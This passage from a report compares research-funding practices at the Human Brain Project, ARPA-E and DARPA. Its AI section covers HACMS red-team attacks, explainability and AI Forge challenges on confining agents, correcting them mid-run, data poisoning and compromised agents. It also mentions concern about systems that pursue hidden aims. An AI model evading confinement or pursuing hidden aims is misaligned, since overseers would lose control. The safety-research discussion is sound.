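The six platforms opened in 2016. Katrin Amunts, who became the project's scientific director that year, said they were "rather independent" of one another at first. In its last three years the project combined much of this work into EBRAINS, an online service where researchers can find brain data, models and software and run simulations on supercomputers. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020) describes wider use of EBRAINS as a key objective of that phase.

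The project did not simulate a whole human brain, but it produced an atlas with more than 200 maps of brain areas, which accounts for differences between people. Its researchers identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex and built a model of about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Other groups developed computer chips modelled on the brain and an implant meant to give blind people some vision. Pipa and colleagues also count more than 3,000 publications and 12 start-up companies. Those totals are hard to interpret because 500 scientists sharing €607 million would have published a great deal under almost any funding system.

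Perhaps the best test of the simulation work is a trial called EPINOV, which recruited 356 people with epilepsy at 11 French hospitals. For each patient, researchers combine brain scans with a mathematical model to estimate where seizures begin, hoping to make surgery more successful. The model grew out of the project's original ambition and is more modest, but surgeons can check its predictions. In mid-2024 Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for the results.

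Their overall verdict is very favourable. They credit the project with a "transformative impact" on several fields and with creating a new community of researchers who work across disciplines. They also think smaller projects could not have brought so many fields together. But all five had taken part in the project's periodic reviews, so they were partly judging work they had helped to oversee. They also relied heavily on the project's own reports and on interviews with people inside the consortium.

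Independent scientists were more divided. John Ngai, who directs the NIH's large brain initiative, thinks EBRAINS is a valuable tool and that collecting data is a defensible aim when the steps to a larger goal are uncertain. O'Leary values the communities the project created but does not want another project like the early HBP. Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and did not see one. David Hansel, another signatory, said the project had never drawn up a list of reasonable questions to answer. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project and a longstanding critic, said he saw only "bits of the brain".

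These verdicts are compatible, because a service can be useful to thousands of researchers without explaining how the brain works. The shift to infrastructure was also smaller than it looks. The grant proposal had included infrastructure from the beginning, but Markram's promise disappeared. Frégnac and a colleague complained in 2014 that the project was turning into "an expensive database-management project", and the protest, for all its success, did not reverse that trend.

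### What the targets measured

The project tracked its performance with 15 indicators, and by the end it had exceeded its targets on nine. It did best mostly on indicators that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data and models to it. By September 2023 the service had 8,475 users at about 1,500 institutions.

Pipa and colleagues admit that these figures do not separate people who logged in once from regular users. They also had no exact number for users outside the consortium. The indicators are evidence that people had heard of EBRAINS and could use it, but weak evidence that it had changed anyone's research.

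In slides from September 2015, the Human Brain Project (2015) described the Commission's first annual review as positive and said the reviewers had found many of the expected goals fulfilled. The project had an obvious interest in reading the review that way. But if the description is fair, the project was meeting its commitments in March 2015, the same month that 25 of the 27 mediators backed a massive overhaul. The mediators were asking whether the commitments the reviewers checked were the right ones.

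Targets can also fail to measure whether the parts of a project connect. Viktor Jirsa, a member of the Human Brain Project's board, said in 2023 that neurorobotics still had "zero link" to the more clinical group. Pipa and colleagues also found that the consortium had only partly connected its robotics with its brain modelling. A team can deliver everything in its own work plan without producing anything another team needs. DARPA had a related difficulty in Strategic Computing, though the parts of that programme were supposed to depend on one another from the start. The Human Brain Project's later managers responded by organising some groups around shared scientific problems, which produced six joint demonstrations, including the epilepsy work.

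Deliverables may well have pushed the scientists away from understanding the brain and towards software, which is easier to finish by a set date. But the mediators had also asked for concrete goals, and the original proposal had called for infrastructure, so deliverables may not explain the whole shift.

Some NIH awards use milestones on a smaller scale, releasing money for a second phase only if the researchers have met the first phase's milestones. That makes most sense when the first phase can settle whether the second is worth paying for, as when a team must show that a measurement works before using it in a large study. The Human Brain Project's ramp-up phase could not settle this, because six working prototypes would show that the consortium could build software, but not whether a simulated brain, if anyone managed to build one, would explain how a real one works.

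## ARPA-E: programme managers' choices against reviewers' scores

The European Commission had outside reviewers to check the Human Brain Project, but no technical expert of its own to redesign the work. ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, has both outside reviewers and programme managers, who can recommend a proposal regardless of its scores. The agency keeps the scores of funded and rejected proposals, so researchers can compare the projects its managers chose with those that would have been funded by score alone. They can't do this for DARPA, which does not use peer review. ARPA-E also records what its managers changed after the award, which gives some evidence on how well managers direct projects, though the evidence on how well they select them is much better.

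ARPA-E's founding act gives programme managers renewable three-year terms and lets them recommend projects without strictly following reviewers' scores, according to *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by a National Academies expert committee. The act also requires them to recommend ending projects that fall short. At the time of the review, the agency had about 15 managers and roughly $280 million a year, a tenth of DARPA's budget. All 32 managers whose careers the committee examined had research doctorates, and 29 were men. About a third had worked only in industry, slightly fewer only in universities, and the rest in both. A manager with a conflict of interest hands the proposal to a colleague, who also runs the project if it wins funding.

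### From concept paper to award

By the end of 2015 ARPA-E had received 10,227 concept papers and encouraged 19% of the applicants to submit full applications. It selected 24% of the full applications, so about one idea in 20 got through both stages. Its "OPEN" competitions, which accept ideas from any area of energy technology, funded about 2% of ideas, while focused programmes, each built by one manager around a technical target, funded about 11%.

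In 2010 the agency launched one of its early focused programmes, on batteries for electric cars. A lithium-ion battery system then typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour, and the agency asked for designs that could reach $250. It picked nine of the 74 scored proposals.

On average, three outside experts read each full proposal and scored it from 1 to 5 on each of likely impact, scientific and technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Most programmes weighted the first three criteria at 30% each and the management plan at 10%.

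### How often managers overruled the scores

Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's internal records of 1,216 full proposals to focused programmes between 2009 and 2015. They left out the OPEN competitions because several managers shared those decisions. To see which proposals a ranking by reviewers' scores would have funded, they took the top-scoring proposals in each programme, up to the number it had selected. The battery programme selected nine, so its cut-off was the ninth-highest mean score.

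Goldstein and Kearney then looked at the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, which had cost $393 million in total. When they ranked proposals by mean score, 55% of these projects fell below their programme's cut-off. The share was 52% when they used the lowest score and 47% when they used the highest, so the result did not depend much on the method of ranking.

If the managers had ignored the scores, the figure would have been around 69%, the agency's rejection rate for full proposals. So they agreed with the reviewers only slightly more often than chance would predict. An extra point of mean score was associated with a 19 percentage point higher chance of selection, compared with about 47 percentage points under a strict ranking.

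On its own, the 55% is weak evidence that the programme managers had different tastes from the reviewers, because a second panel might have disagreed with the first about as often. In the large experiment on NIH proposals, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2. If ARPA-E's reviewers were no more consistent, and a fresh group of three had ranked the same proposals and funded 31% of them, about 61% of its choices would have fallen below the first group's cut-off. With a reliability of 0.5, the lowest figure for the Norwegian funders, the share would still be about 47%. (Both estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve.) The kinds of proposal the managers favoured are better evidence of a difference in taste.

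The committee examined a different set of projects and found that 49% of the choices were low-scoring. The share ranged from about 30% in some focused programmes to 91% in others, so some managers probably deferred to reviewers much more than others. The committee's figure is not independent of Goldstein and Kearney's, because they did its statistical work as consultants.

### What the managers preferred

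Suppose reviewers score two proposals in the same programme, giving the first 4, 4 and 4 and the second 5, 4 and 2. The second proposal, on which they disagree, has a mean of 3.67 and loses to the first, with a mean of 4, if proposals are ranked by mean score.

Goldstein and Kearney estimated how the chance of selection at ARPA-E varied with the mean and with the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean. In their regression, each extra point of mean score adds 0.251 to the probability of selection and each extra point of standard deviation adds 0.137. The contested proposal is a third of a point behind on the mean, which costs it about 8 percentage points. But its standard deviation is 1.53, compared with zero for its rival, which gains it about 21. Overall:

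(−0.33 × 0.251) + (1.53 × 0.137) ≈ 0.13

The contested proposal is therefore about 13 percentage points likelier to be a winner at ARPA-E, although it would have lost under a ranking.

That number is less reliable than it looks because most proposals had between two and four reviews. With two reviews, the standard deviation only measures the gap between two scores. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of the spread in scores was no longer statistically significant.

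The evidence that managers favoured proposals with one strong supporter holds up better. In a regression that included both the highest and the lowest score, an extra point on the highest score was associated with a 16-percentage-point rise in the chance of selection, while the lowest score made almost no difference. By that estimate, a proposal scored 5, 4 and 2 would still be about 11 percentage points more likely to be selected than one scored 4, 4 and 4. When Goldstein and Kearney also controlled for the middle score, the effect of the highest score fell to about 6 percentage points, though it became larger and statistically stronger once they excluded proposals with few reviews. Managers apparently wanted at least one reviewer to love a proposal and did not mind much if another hated it. This is a real difference between the managers and a panel, because a second panel that ranked by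 mean score would have had no obvious reason to favour proposals that had split the first.

The managers may not have looked at the scores. Several said in interviews that they ignored them and read the comments, and some gave less weight to reviewers writing outside their field. Managers also read the proposals themselves, so a manager and an enthusiastic reviewer may have noticed the same strength. Scores for merit and impact predicted what managers chose, but scores for the team's qualifications and management plan hardly did.

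The evidence that managers favoured original ideas is thinner. Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 adjectives from the reviewers' comments, and only "creative" still predicted selection after allowing for the mean score. If one of three reviewers called a proposal creative, its chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher. But the word appeared in only 2% of reviews, and with 15 words tested, there is a fair chance that one would predict selection by luck. The much more common words "novel", "new" and "innovative" did not reliably predict selection. ARPA-E's reviewers also did not seem especially timid, given what the NIH studies found about panels and novelty. Those who described a proposal as risky or ambitious gave higher scores on average than those who did not.

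Some low-scoring proposals probably won because they were different from the rest. The battery programme paid for new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium, so that one approach might succeed if the others failed. Half of the reviewers had written six reviews or fewer, and someone who has seen only six proposals cannot know that the agency already has four similar anodes, whereas the manager has read every proposal. This advantage comes from seeing all the proposals, not from boldness, and a panel could share it if its members also saw them all and chose a set instead of ranking them one by one.

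### How the overruled choices turned out

By the end of 2015, 45% of the completed projects had produced a scientific paper and 42% a patent application. By early 2016, 32% had some commercial result, such as private investment, a new company or a product on sale. Goldstein and Kearney compared projects with mean scores above and below the cut-off, adjusting for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the original award. Projects below the cut-off were about 6 percentage points less likely to have produced a paper, 3 points more likely to have produced a patent application and 3 points more likely to have had commercial results. None of these differences was statistically significant.

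With only 165 projects, though, a large difference could have gone undetected. For patent applications, the data are consistent with the low-scoring projects doing anywhere from 20 points worse to 25 points better.

Projects whose lowest score fell below the cut-off did seem to do worse. They were 14 percentage points less likely to have led to a patent application and 11 points less likely to have produced any of the outputs that Goldstein and Kearney counted. These were two of 15 comparisons, so the differences may be due to chance. If they are not, the harsh reviewers had spotted real weaknesses, and managers were wrong to give those reviewers' scores so little weight.

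A bigger gap is that nobody knows what happened to the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down. The comparison included only projects that a manager had wanted to fund. Managers presumably backed a low-scoring proposal only when they saw something in it that the reviewers had missed, but needed less reason to back a high-scoring one. The similar results suggest that managers were not wasting money when they overruled reviewers, but do not show that they chose better than a ranking by score would have. ARPA-E could test this by spending a small part of each programme's budget on the best-scoring proposals its manager had rejected, and following those projects and the manager's choices for ten years or more.

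A longer study might also produce a different result. Goldstein and Kearney expect that the low-scoring projects could end up with more outright failures and more great successes, even if the average is the same. Early papers and patents would not show that difference. Goldstein and Kearney disclose that Kearney invests through a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

### Managing projects after selection

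A team can lose its ARPA-E funding over a quarterly report. Each quarter the programme manager rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major milestone and may not recover. In the data the National Academies examined, 55% of these ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red.

About a third of the projects rated red had improved to yellow or green by the next quarter, and some that stayed red for several quarters still ran to the end. Many red projects would presumably have lost their funding under DARPA's strict go/no-go rules of the Tether years. When a team misses a target, ARPA-E's managers first ask why. They may lower, postpone or drop the target if it was unrealistic. If a team reaches a target too easily, they may make later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share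 with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database did not record changes to the wording or date of an existing milestone.

On average, projects gained half a year and $200,000. Managers ended 25 early, nearly always after a red rating. The assessment gives the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the termination rate was either about 6% or about 11%, both low for an agency that invites high-risk projects.

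Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that programme managers changed project timelines more readily than budgets, and reacted more strongly to bad performance than to good. Projects that managers had shortened or cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management reduces the risk of a portfolio, which lets an agency take more risk when it selects projects.

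Their findings suggest that managers mostly cut the weaker projects, which fits that conclusion. But a cut can itself reduce a team's output, because people who have just lost a year of funding may never write up what they found. No comparable group of ARPA-E projects ran without active management, so nobody can say how much the managers' interventions added.

The committee also checked whether projects suffered when their manager left, a concern with short terms. About 70% of projects changed manager at least once. These were no more likely than the others to end early or to finish on a red rating, and they were more likely to lead to a patent application. The patent result may be misleading, because the analysis adjusted for a project's planned length but not for later extensions. A project that runs longer has more time both to change managers and to file for a patent.

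### When stopping early pays

The power to end projects is useful only if a manager can tell partway through which ones are failing. Suppose a project's first stage costs $1 million and its second costs $2 million. The project has a 10% chance of returning $40 million and otherwise returns nothing. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of high-risk research.

| What the manager does after the first stage | Calculation | Expected value |
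|---|---|---|
| Always continues | 10% × 40 − 3 | 1.0 |
| Reviews the project and is always right | 10% × (40 − 2) − 1 | 2.8 |
| Flips a coin | 50% × (10% × 40 − 2) − 1 | 0 |

A perfect review nearly triples the project's value, because the agency pays for the second stage only when it will succeed. Deciding by coin flip eliminates the value, because it saves money by ending half of the failures but also ends half of the successes.

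Ending a project that would have succeeded loses 38, far more than the 2 wasted by continuing a hopeless one. A review that caught every failure but also ended half of the good projects would be worth 0.9, slightly less than no review. After the first stage, the manager should continue a project as long as its chance of success is above 5%, half the initial chance. This is a good reason to be forgiving about missed milestones, and may help explain why ARPA-E's managers extended so many projects and ended so few.

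It also shows how control can affect selection. Without a review, the project is worth starting only if its chance of success is at least 7.5%, but a perfect review lowers that threshold to 2.6%. An agency that can recognise failure early can therefore back projects with a much lower chance of success, as Azoulay and colleagues suspected when they argued that the parts of the ARPA model strengthen one another.

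In this example, a perfect reviewer would end nine projects in ten, but ARPA-E ended at most one in ten. Perhaps its projects were safer than the agency suggested, or perhaps successful and failing projects were still hard to tell apart after a year or two. In the second case, active management would have done less to control risk than its supporters hope. The example also leaves out that a team expecting a strict review may choose a method that will pass instead of one with a better chance of the large payoff.

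### What the agency has produced

When the National Academies assessed ARPA-E, it was only about six years old, and the committee did not expect any of its programmes to have transformed the energy industry yet. To show how long that can take, the committee compared the cost of storing information on different media. Punch cards improved but never caught up with printed paper. Magnetic tape and disks did overtake it, but both took more than 40 years and stalled for long periods, so anyone assessing them in their sixth year would have had little evidence to judge by.

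So the National Academies looked for early signs of success. By the middle of 2015, 581 journal articles and 74 patents had acknowledged ARPA-E funding. The agency said in 2016 that 45 of its projects had attracted more than $1.25 billion in private investment and that 36 had led to new companies. The National Academies committee concluded that the agency was making progress and recommended that it keep giving managers wide discretion. It found no sign that the managers' willingness to take risks had lowered average performance in the short term. This finding relied on much the same data as Goldstein and Kearney's later paper, so the agreement between the two is little additional evidence.

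The committee was less sure about the advisers who help teams prepare to sell their inventions. Every project has an adviser, and teams agree commercial milestones as well as technical ones. Small companies found this useful, but experienced firms said it added little. The committee also worried that a team still trying to prove its technology could lose time chasing investors to meet a commercial milestone. It suggested making full commercial plans optional.

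Other parts of the Department of Energy have copied some of ARPA-E's practices. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme manager, later ran the department's much larger office for energy efficiency and renewable energy. He gave programme managers there more power over awards, hired some key staff on limited terms and used agreements that the office could end if a team missed its milestones. He told the committee that he had deliberately not tried to turn the office into another ARPA-E. The head of the fossil energy office answered "no" when the committee asked whether any of ARPA-E's methods could or should spread to the rest of the department.

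Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) describes a later study, led by Anna Goldstein, that compared 25 start-ups funded in ARPA-E's first round of awards with 1,262 other clean-technology start-ups of the same age. After their awards, the ARPA-E companies patented at twice the rate of the others. But they did no better at surviving, raising venture capital or finding a buyer than companies funded by the renewable energy office, or than companies that had not applied to ARPA-E. Only the start-ups that ARPA-E had rejected did worse.

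Winners may have done better than rejected applicants because managers chose well or because the money helped, and the study cannot separate the two. Patent counts are also ambiguous. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee whose report led to ARPA-E's creation, told Physics Today that some inventors file four or five patents where one would do, to impress funders. Still, if ARPA-E was backing riskier companies, it is to the agency's credit that they did no worse than the others.

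Danielson thought the study had missed the successes that mattered. It left out companies formed out of university research after an award, including QuantumScape, a Stanford battery firm that was about to go public at a value of $3.3 billion. He counted three ARPA-E-backed companies worth a combined $8.5 billion, about 2.5 times the agency's total spending. He is right that a few large wins should decide how the agency is judged. But these figures were investors' valuations rather than money returned to taxpayers, the companies had other backers, and Danielson's investment firm held a stake in QuantumScape. Goldstein replied that she had included only start-ups that already existed when they won their awards, to compare like with like.

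Arunava Majumdar, the agency's first director, said its job was to research breakthrough technologies, not to create businesses. The think tank ITIF (2021) pointed out that a typical award of $3 million to $4 million is too small to take an invention from a working prototype to commercial scale. In 2020 ARPA-E began making larger follow-on awards to its most successful projects, starting with $19.9 million for a maker of sodium-ion batteries. A programme manager can choose and steer a project well and still see it fail because nobody funds the next stage. This is less of a worry for DARPA's managers when one of the armed services wants to buy the result.

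ARPA-E's budget has always been less secure than DARPA's. Because Congress might give it nothing in some years, the agency sets aside the full cost of each project at the start, and it rarely plans decades ahead as DARPA can. The Trump administration proposed cutting ARPA-E's budget to $200 million for the 2026 financial year. Congress settled on about $350 million, down from $460 million, according to *ARPA-E Survives Proposed 57% Cut but Loses $110M in Energy Research Funding* (Almeida, 2026), an article on a grant-search company's website. The agency still runs both focused programmes and OPEN competitions. According to the Department of Energy (2025), ARPA-E has held an OPEN competition every three years since 2009, most recently in 2024.

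Money already set aside can also be withdrawn. Clean Air Task Force's *The High Cost of Retreat* reports that in October 2025 the Department of Energy cancelled 321 energy awards worth about $7.56 billion. In April 2026 the department told Congress that it had reviewed 2,271 projects and would keep or modify 1,951. *What Exactly Does “Rescoping” Mean?*, by Boyea, Daly and colleagues, explains that a modification might mean removing solar work to suit the administration's priorities. These figures cover the whole department and do not show how many projects were ARPA-E's. Programme managers also change and end projects midway, but the department did so for political reasons rather than because of the researchers' findings.

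## DARPA's programmes on reliable AI, from HACMS to AI Forge

DARPA has no reviewers' scores like ARPA-E's, so its recent work on reliable software and AI is better evidence about control than about selection. HACMS, a software security programme that ended in 2017, gave its researchers some of the hardest tests in the history of DARPA's computing programmes. AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF announced in June 2026, is much closer to AI safety and limits each project to a year.

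### HACMS

In 2011 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that attackers could replace all the software in an ordinary car without touching it. Military vehicles also depend on small built-in computers, so DARPA started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether formal verification could protect them. Security Affairs' *DARPA HACMS program for a software without pervasive vulnerability* reported that the programme was originally planned to take four years and cost $60 million.

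Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed HACMS at some point, give the fullest account of it in *The HACMS program* (2017). They set researchers a narrow problem, in which an attacker could know everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but could reach it only remotely. The researchers could assume that the hardware worked correctly, and they dealt only with programming errors, which are one of many ways into a computer.

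Each team worked on two vehicles, one open to everyone in the programme and one restricted. Researchers developed their methods on the open vehicle, and the restricted vehicle's own experts then applied those methods to it. The aircraft team used a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots.

A "red team" of professional hackers first attacked the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The programme then ran in three phases of 18 months. At the end of each, the researchers had to give the red team working vehicles to attack again. The red team also checked that the vehicles still did their jobs, because researchers could otherwise have secured a drone by removing parts it needed, such as its radio. The tests on the aircraft became harder over time.

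| Stage | What the researchers had built | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Six weeks, all documents and source code | They took control of the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1 | New quadcopter software, including about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code | The same | They failed to break in |
| Phase 2 | A verified partition between critical software and an ordinary, unverified camera system, on both aircraft | The same, plus full control of the unverified part | They wrecked the quadcopter's camera system but could not affect its flight |
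| Phase 3 | A verified "geofence" that keeps the helicopter inside a set area | A dishonest maintenance worker or an infected camera | The helicopter stayed inside the area |

The helicopter's flight tests took place 18 months ahead of schedule, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled. DARPA's case study *HACMS* describes one attack during a flight with two test pilots on board.

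These tests were better than the one DARPA set for its self-driving vehicle in the 1980s, which was a demonstration the contractor could rehearse. Nobody can rehearse for attackers who study the code before choosing where to attack. Even so, a failed attack proves little by itself, because a hostile government could spend far longer than six weeks trying.

Most of the confidence comes from the mathematical proofs, which hold only if their assumptions do. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy had proved correct. Another researcher later tested various compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, in a part that the proof did not cover and in its assumptions about the hardware. In 2021, DARPA tested HACMS more openly by inviting anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to try to take over the quadcopter. Nobody managed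 it, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

DARPA could put this work on a schedule because researchers elsewhere had already done the slowest part. CompCert and seL4 both existed before HACMS, and Fisher and colleagues call them crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. An Australian group built seL4, a small operating-system core that later provided the partition in Phase 2. The group spent about two person-years writing it, another 11 proving it correct, and nine more improving its tools. The proof was about 480,000 lines long, for 10,000 lines of code.

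The managers chose well because they noticed that formal verification, after decades of disappointment, had become practical. They came from a very small field, with fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide by a 2006 estimate. A manager who knows such a field well will usually know the contractors too. Launchbury, for example, founded Galois, which created the programming language for the quadcopter's new software, according to Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*.

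DARPA (2025) reports that the tools are publicly available and that parts of the US government, the defence industry and commercial firms have adopted them. The agency has also applied them to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The Australian group moved on to another DARPA project, CASE, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. Proofs on this scale remain expensive, and Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever verify all software so thoroughly. They recommend concentrating verification on the parts that protect everything else.

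HACMS is less helpful for AI safety than its results might suggest. To prove that a program is correct, researchers need an exact statement of what it should do, which is harder to write for "do what the operator would want" than for "stay inside this area". Fisher and colleagues also advise writing a program and its proof together, because verifying a finished program is harder. Neural network developers can't easily do that, since training produces a finished network whose inner logic nobody wrote. Formal verification looks more promising for the ordinary software around an AI system, where a verified partition could confine the AI as it confined the camera. ARIA, the British agency, is also funding work on formal verification for AI.

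### Explainable AI

While HACMS was finishing, DARPA started a programme to help people understand AI systems that nobody could verify. The plan dates from 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues.

David Gunning, who led the XAI programme, began with the person using the system. His *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists what users would want to know, including why the system made one choice rather than another, when it would fail and how to correct it. Answering these questions well requires an explainable model, a clear way to present the explanation, and some knowledge of what makes an explanation work for people. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, reports that the developer teams took on the first two. Gunning's 2016 briefing to possible bidders,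 also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the psychology of explanation as a separate technical area.

The teams worked on systems that pick out events of interest from a mixture of media, and on systems that decide what an autonomous machine should do in simulated missions. DARPA wanted the programme to end with a library of software that others could build on, according to the call for proposals quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*.

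Success was harder to define and test than in HACMS, where a red team could try to break into a helicopter's controls. Gunning and Aha wanted users to trust AI systems "appropriately", that is, to trust them when they are right and doubt them when they are wrong. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer could please users and leave them worse off than no explanation. To test whether users' trust is appropriate, researchers have to watch them use the system, and the result depends on who they are and how hard their task is.

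By 2026 DARPA was still asking for much the same thing. *AI Forge*, its report setting out the problems for its new programme, says that many methods show which features were associated with a decision but not what inside the system caused it. It adds that the methods do not scale, and that automating them could produce convincing but untrue explanations.

That is disappointing five years after Explainable AI ended, though AI had also changed a great deal in the meantime. Explainable AI's call for proposals covered systems that classified data or chose actions in a simulation. AI Forge has to cover agents, which are AI systems that make plans and use other software to carry them out. A four-year programme in AI can produce good answers about systems that matter less by the time it ends.

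DARPA is also still pursuing proofs. In February 2026 it invited proposals for CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering). Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, explains that DARPA considers assurance weak when a reasoning program is simply attached to a language model, as is usual. DARPA wants researchers to integrate machine learning closely with automated reasoning, in which software reaches conclusions by strict logical steps. The resulting components should be backed by proofs, run fast enough to be useful, and be reusable in both defence and commercial systems.

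### How AI Forge got its questions

The idea for AI Forge came from the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025, not from a programme manager. The plan called for a research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the government's standards institute.

Interpretability means that people can understand how AI systems behave and make decisions. Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working under deliberate attack. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that reliably do what people intend, which includes much of what other funders call alignment research. One control challenge covers training goals that fail to capture what people wanted, and skills that worked in training but lead to disaster in a new situation.

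| Area | The five challenges, in brief |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions; trace failures that build up over many steps, without looking inside the model; automate explanations and check them; make agents' planning and use of tools traceable; judge AI-generated science that goes beyond human expertise |
| Control | Build models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help; keep a record of where every component came from; confine agents securely; correct agents while they are running; design tests that predict how agents will perform in real use |
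| Adversarial robustness | Cope with corrupted training data; defend against attackers who adapt; keep groups of agents working when some are compromised; protect systems that go on learning after release; agree on common measures of robustness |

DARPA chose these 15 challenges after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA mentions no universities among the participants, although universities will do all the research. The agency plans to revise the list every six months.

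ARPA-E, by contrast, leaves the search for a question to a single manager. The companies and agencies know where AI systems are failing them, and they may be more willing to adopt answers to questions they helped to write. But a list that so many organisations agree on is likely to leave out problems that only one of them considers important. Peer-review panels face the same objection when they average their scores. The challenges are broad enough, though, to give applicants a lot of freedom.

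### Who picks the projects

AI Forge has a DARPA programme manager, Matthew Marge, but he does not appear to choose the projects alone. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the selection process. Riverside Research, the non-profit administrator, collects summaries of up to five pages from teams and passes them to a Governing Council. The council invites some of the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners. Riverside Research then negotiates the contracts. After a year, the winning teams demonstrate their results to the council.

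GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including the NSF and the Navy, but not the members of the council. Marge may have a lot of influence over the council, but formally a committee makes the decision, and the programme manager has much less discretion here than at IPTO. The process also differs from ordinary peer review.

Universities also do some of the selecting, because each may submit only one proposal per round, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. At a university with several strong AI groups, an unusual idea may have to compete with other groups' proposals before the council sees it, though the rules allow researchers to join other universities' teams.

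DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), which asked universities about their capabilities, lists funding of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with several awards expected each year. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million, with computing costs listed separately. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and DARPA wants teams to share their results under open licences.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its questions and calls this proof of urgent demand. The responses described what each university could do, so they show wide interest but not how many good projects there are. The first application round has since closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In late August 2026 the company's site still listed no active projects, and DARPA's programme page announces no awards. AI Forge therefore has no research results yet by which to judge its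 council's choices.

### What fits into a year

DARPA could not have paid for seL4 through AI Forge. The Australian group's work took 22 person-years. Finishing it in 12 months would have required 22 people working at once, and the first round's funding cap would have left about $68,000 for each person, including overheads. Proofs also depend on one another, so the group probably couldn't have divided the work that way however much money it had.

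The armed services can fund research for longer. *All AI News and AI Intelligence* reports that the Army Research Office is giving a team led by the University of Maryland $7.5 million over five years to study whether star-shaped brain cells could provide models for new AI systems. That is $1.5 million a year, the same as the AI Forge cap, but the Maryland team can expect to support a new doctoral student until she finishes.

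GovSignals expects a new AI Forge call about every six months, so teams can apply again. A team that wants to continue without a gap would probably have to apply about halfway through its year, when it has only a few months of results. DARPA may have changed the challenges by then. As in Manso's model, a researcher in that position has good reason to choose a method she already knows will produce something.

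The one-year limit will matter more for some challenges than others. In a year, a team could build a secure environment for agents and have outsiders attack it, or check whether a safety test predicts what an agent does in a more realistic setting. Finding out why a network's skills go wrong in new situations is less predictable. A year might be long enough to show that a method works on one model, but not that it will still work on models released two years later.

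There is still a reasonable case for short projects. AI changes quickly, as DARPA learned from its Explainable AI programme, and a bad idea costs the agency only one year's money. Short projects also let DARPA try more ideas and see which deserve more funding. DARPA hopes that AI companies will continue the promising work once the agency has reduced the risk.

That hope fits poorly with the reason for the programme. DARPA picked these problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff and private industry has neglected them. A year of progress may change a company's mind about a tool it can use straight away, but is less likely to change its mind about basic science. For its slower challenges, AI Forge would need something like ARPA-E's larger follow-on awards.

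### AICRAFT and the argument over military money

DARPA has also paid for a much smaller experiment, AICRAFT, aimed at alignment researchers. AE Studio, the company that runs it, invited applications until 27 March 2026. It planned to choose six researchers and give each a team of engineers for two weeks to test one risky idea. Each researcher would spend about two hours a week on the project and receive $1,000. AE Studio would then recommend promising pilots to DARPA for another three months of work.

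AE Studio suspects that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, and it asked for ideas that no employer or ordinary funder would support. It chose among them itself, based on a 500-word summary and a short call. This approach takes little effort and can show whether an idea deserves more attention, as long as the idea is ready for an experiment. It offers little to a theorist who is still working out what to test.

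The call for applicants started an argument about whether alignment researchers should take military money. One critic wrote that armed forces are about the worst organisations to trust with advanced AI, because they have reasons to make it dangerous on purpose, and that aligning an AI system with a military's wishes makes it a better weapon. The critic wanted AI systems to have firm principles of their own, such as respect for peace and the law. The critic also objected to helping the Pentagon while, as the critic saw it, the United States was breaking international law in Iran and Venezuela.

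Defenders of AICRAFT replied that it falls under 6.1, the Pentagon's category for basic research, and so resembles an NSF grant more than a weapons contract. They also argued that the military will build AI systems whatever alignment researchers do, and that those systems will be less safe if the researchers stay away. They added that armed forces have a strong interest in alignment, because they cannot use a system that might pursue hidden aims. Telling an AI to value peace, they said, is not a technical proposal.

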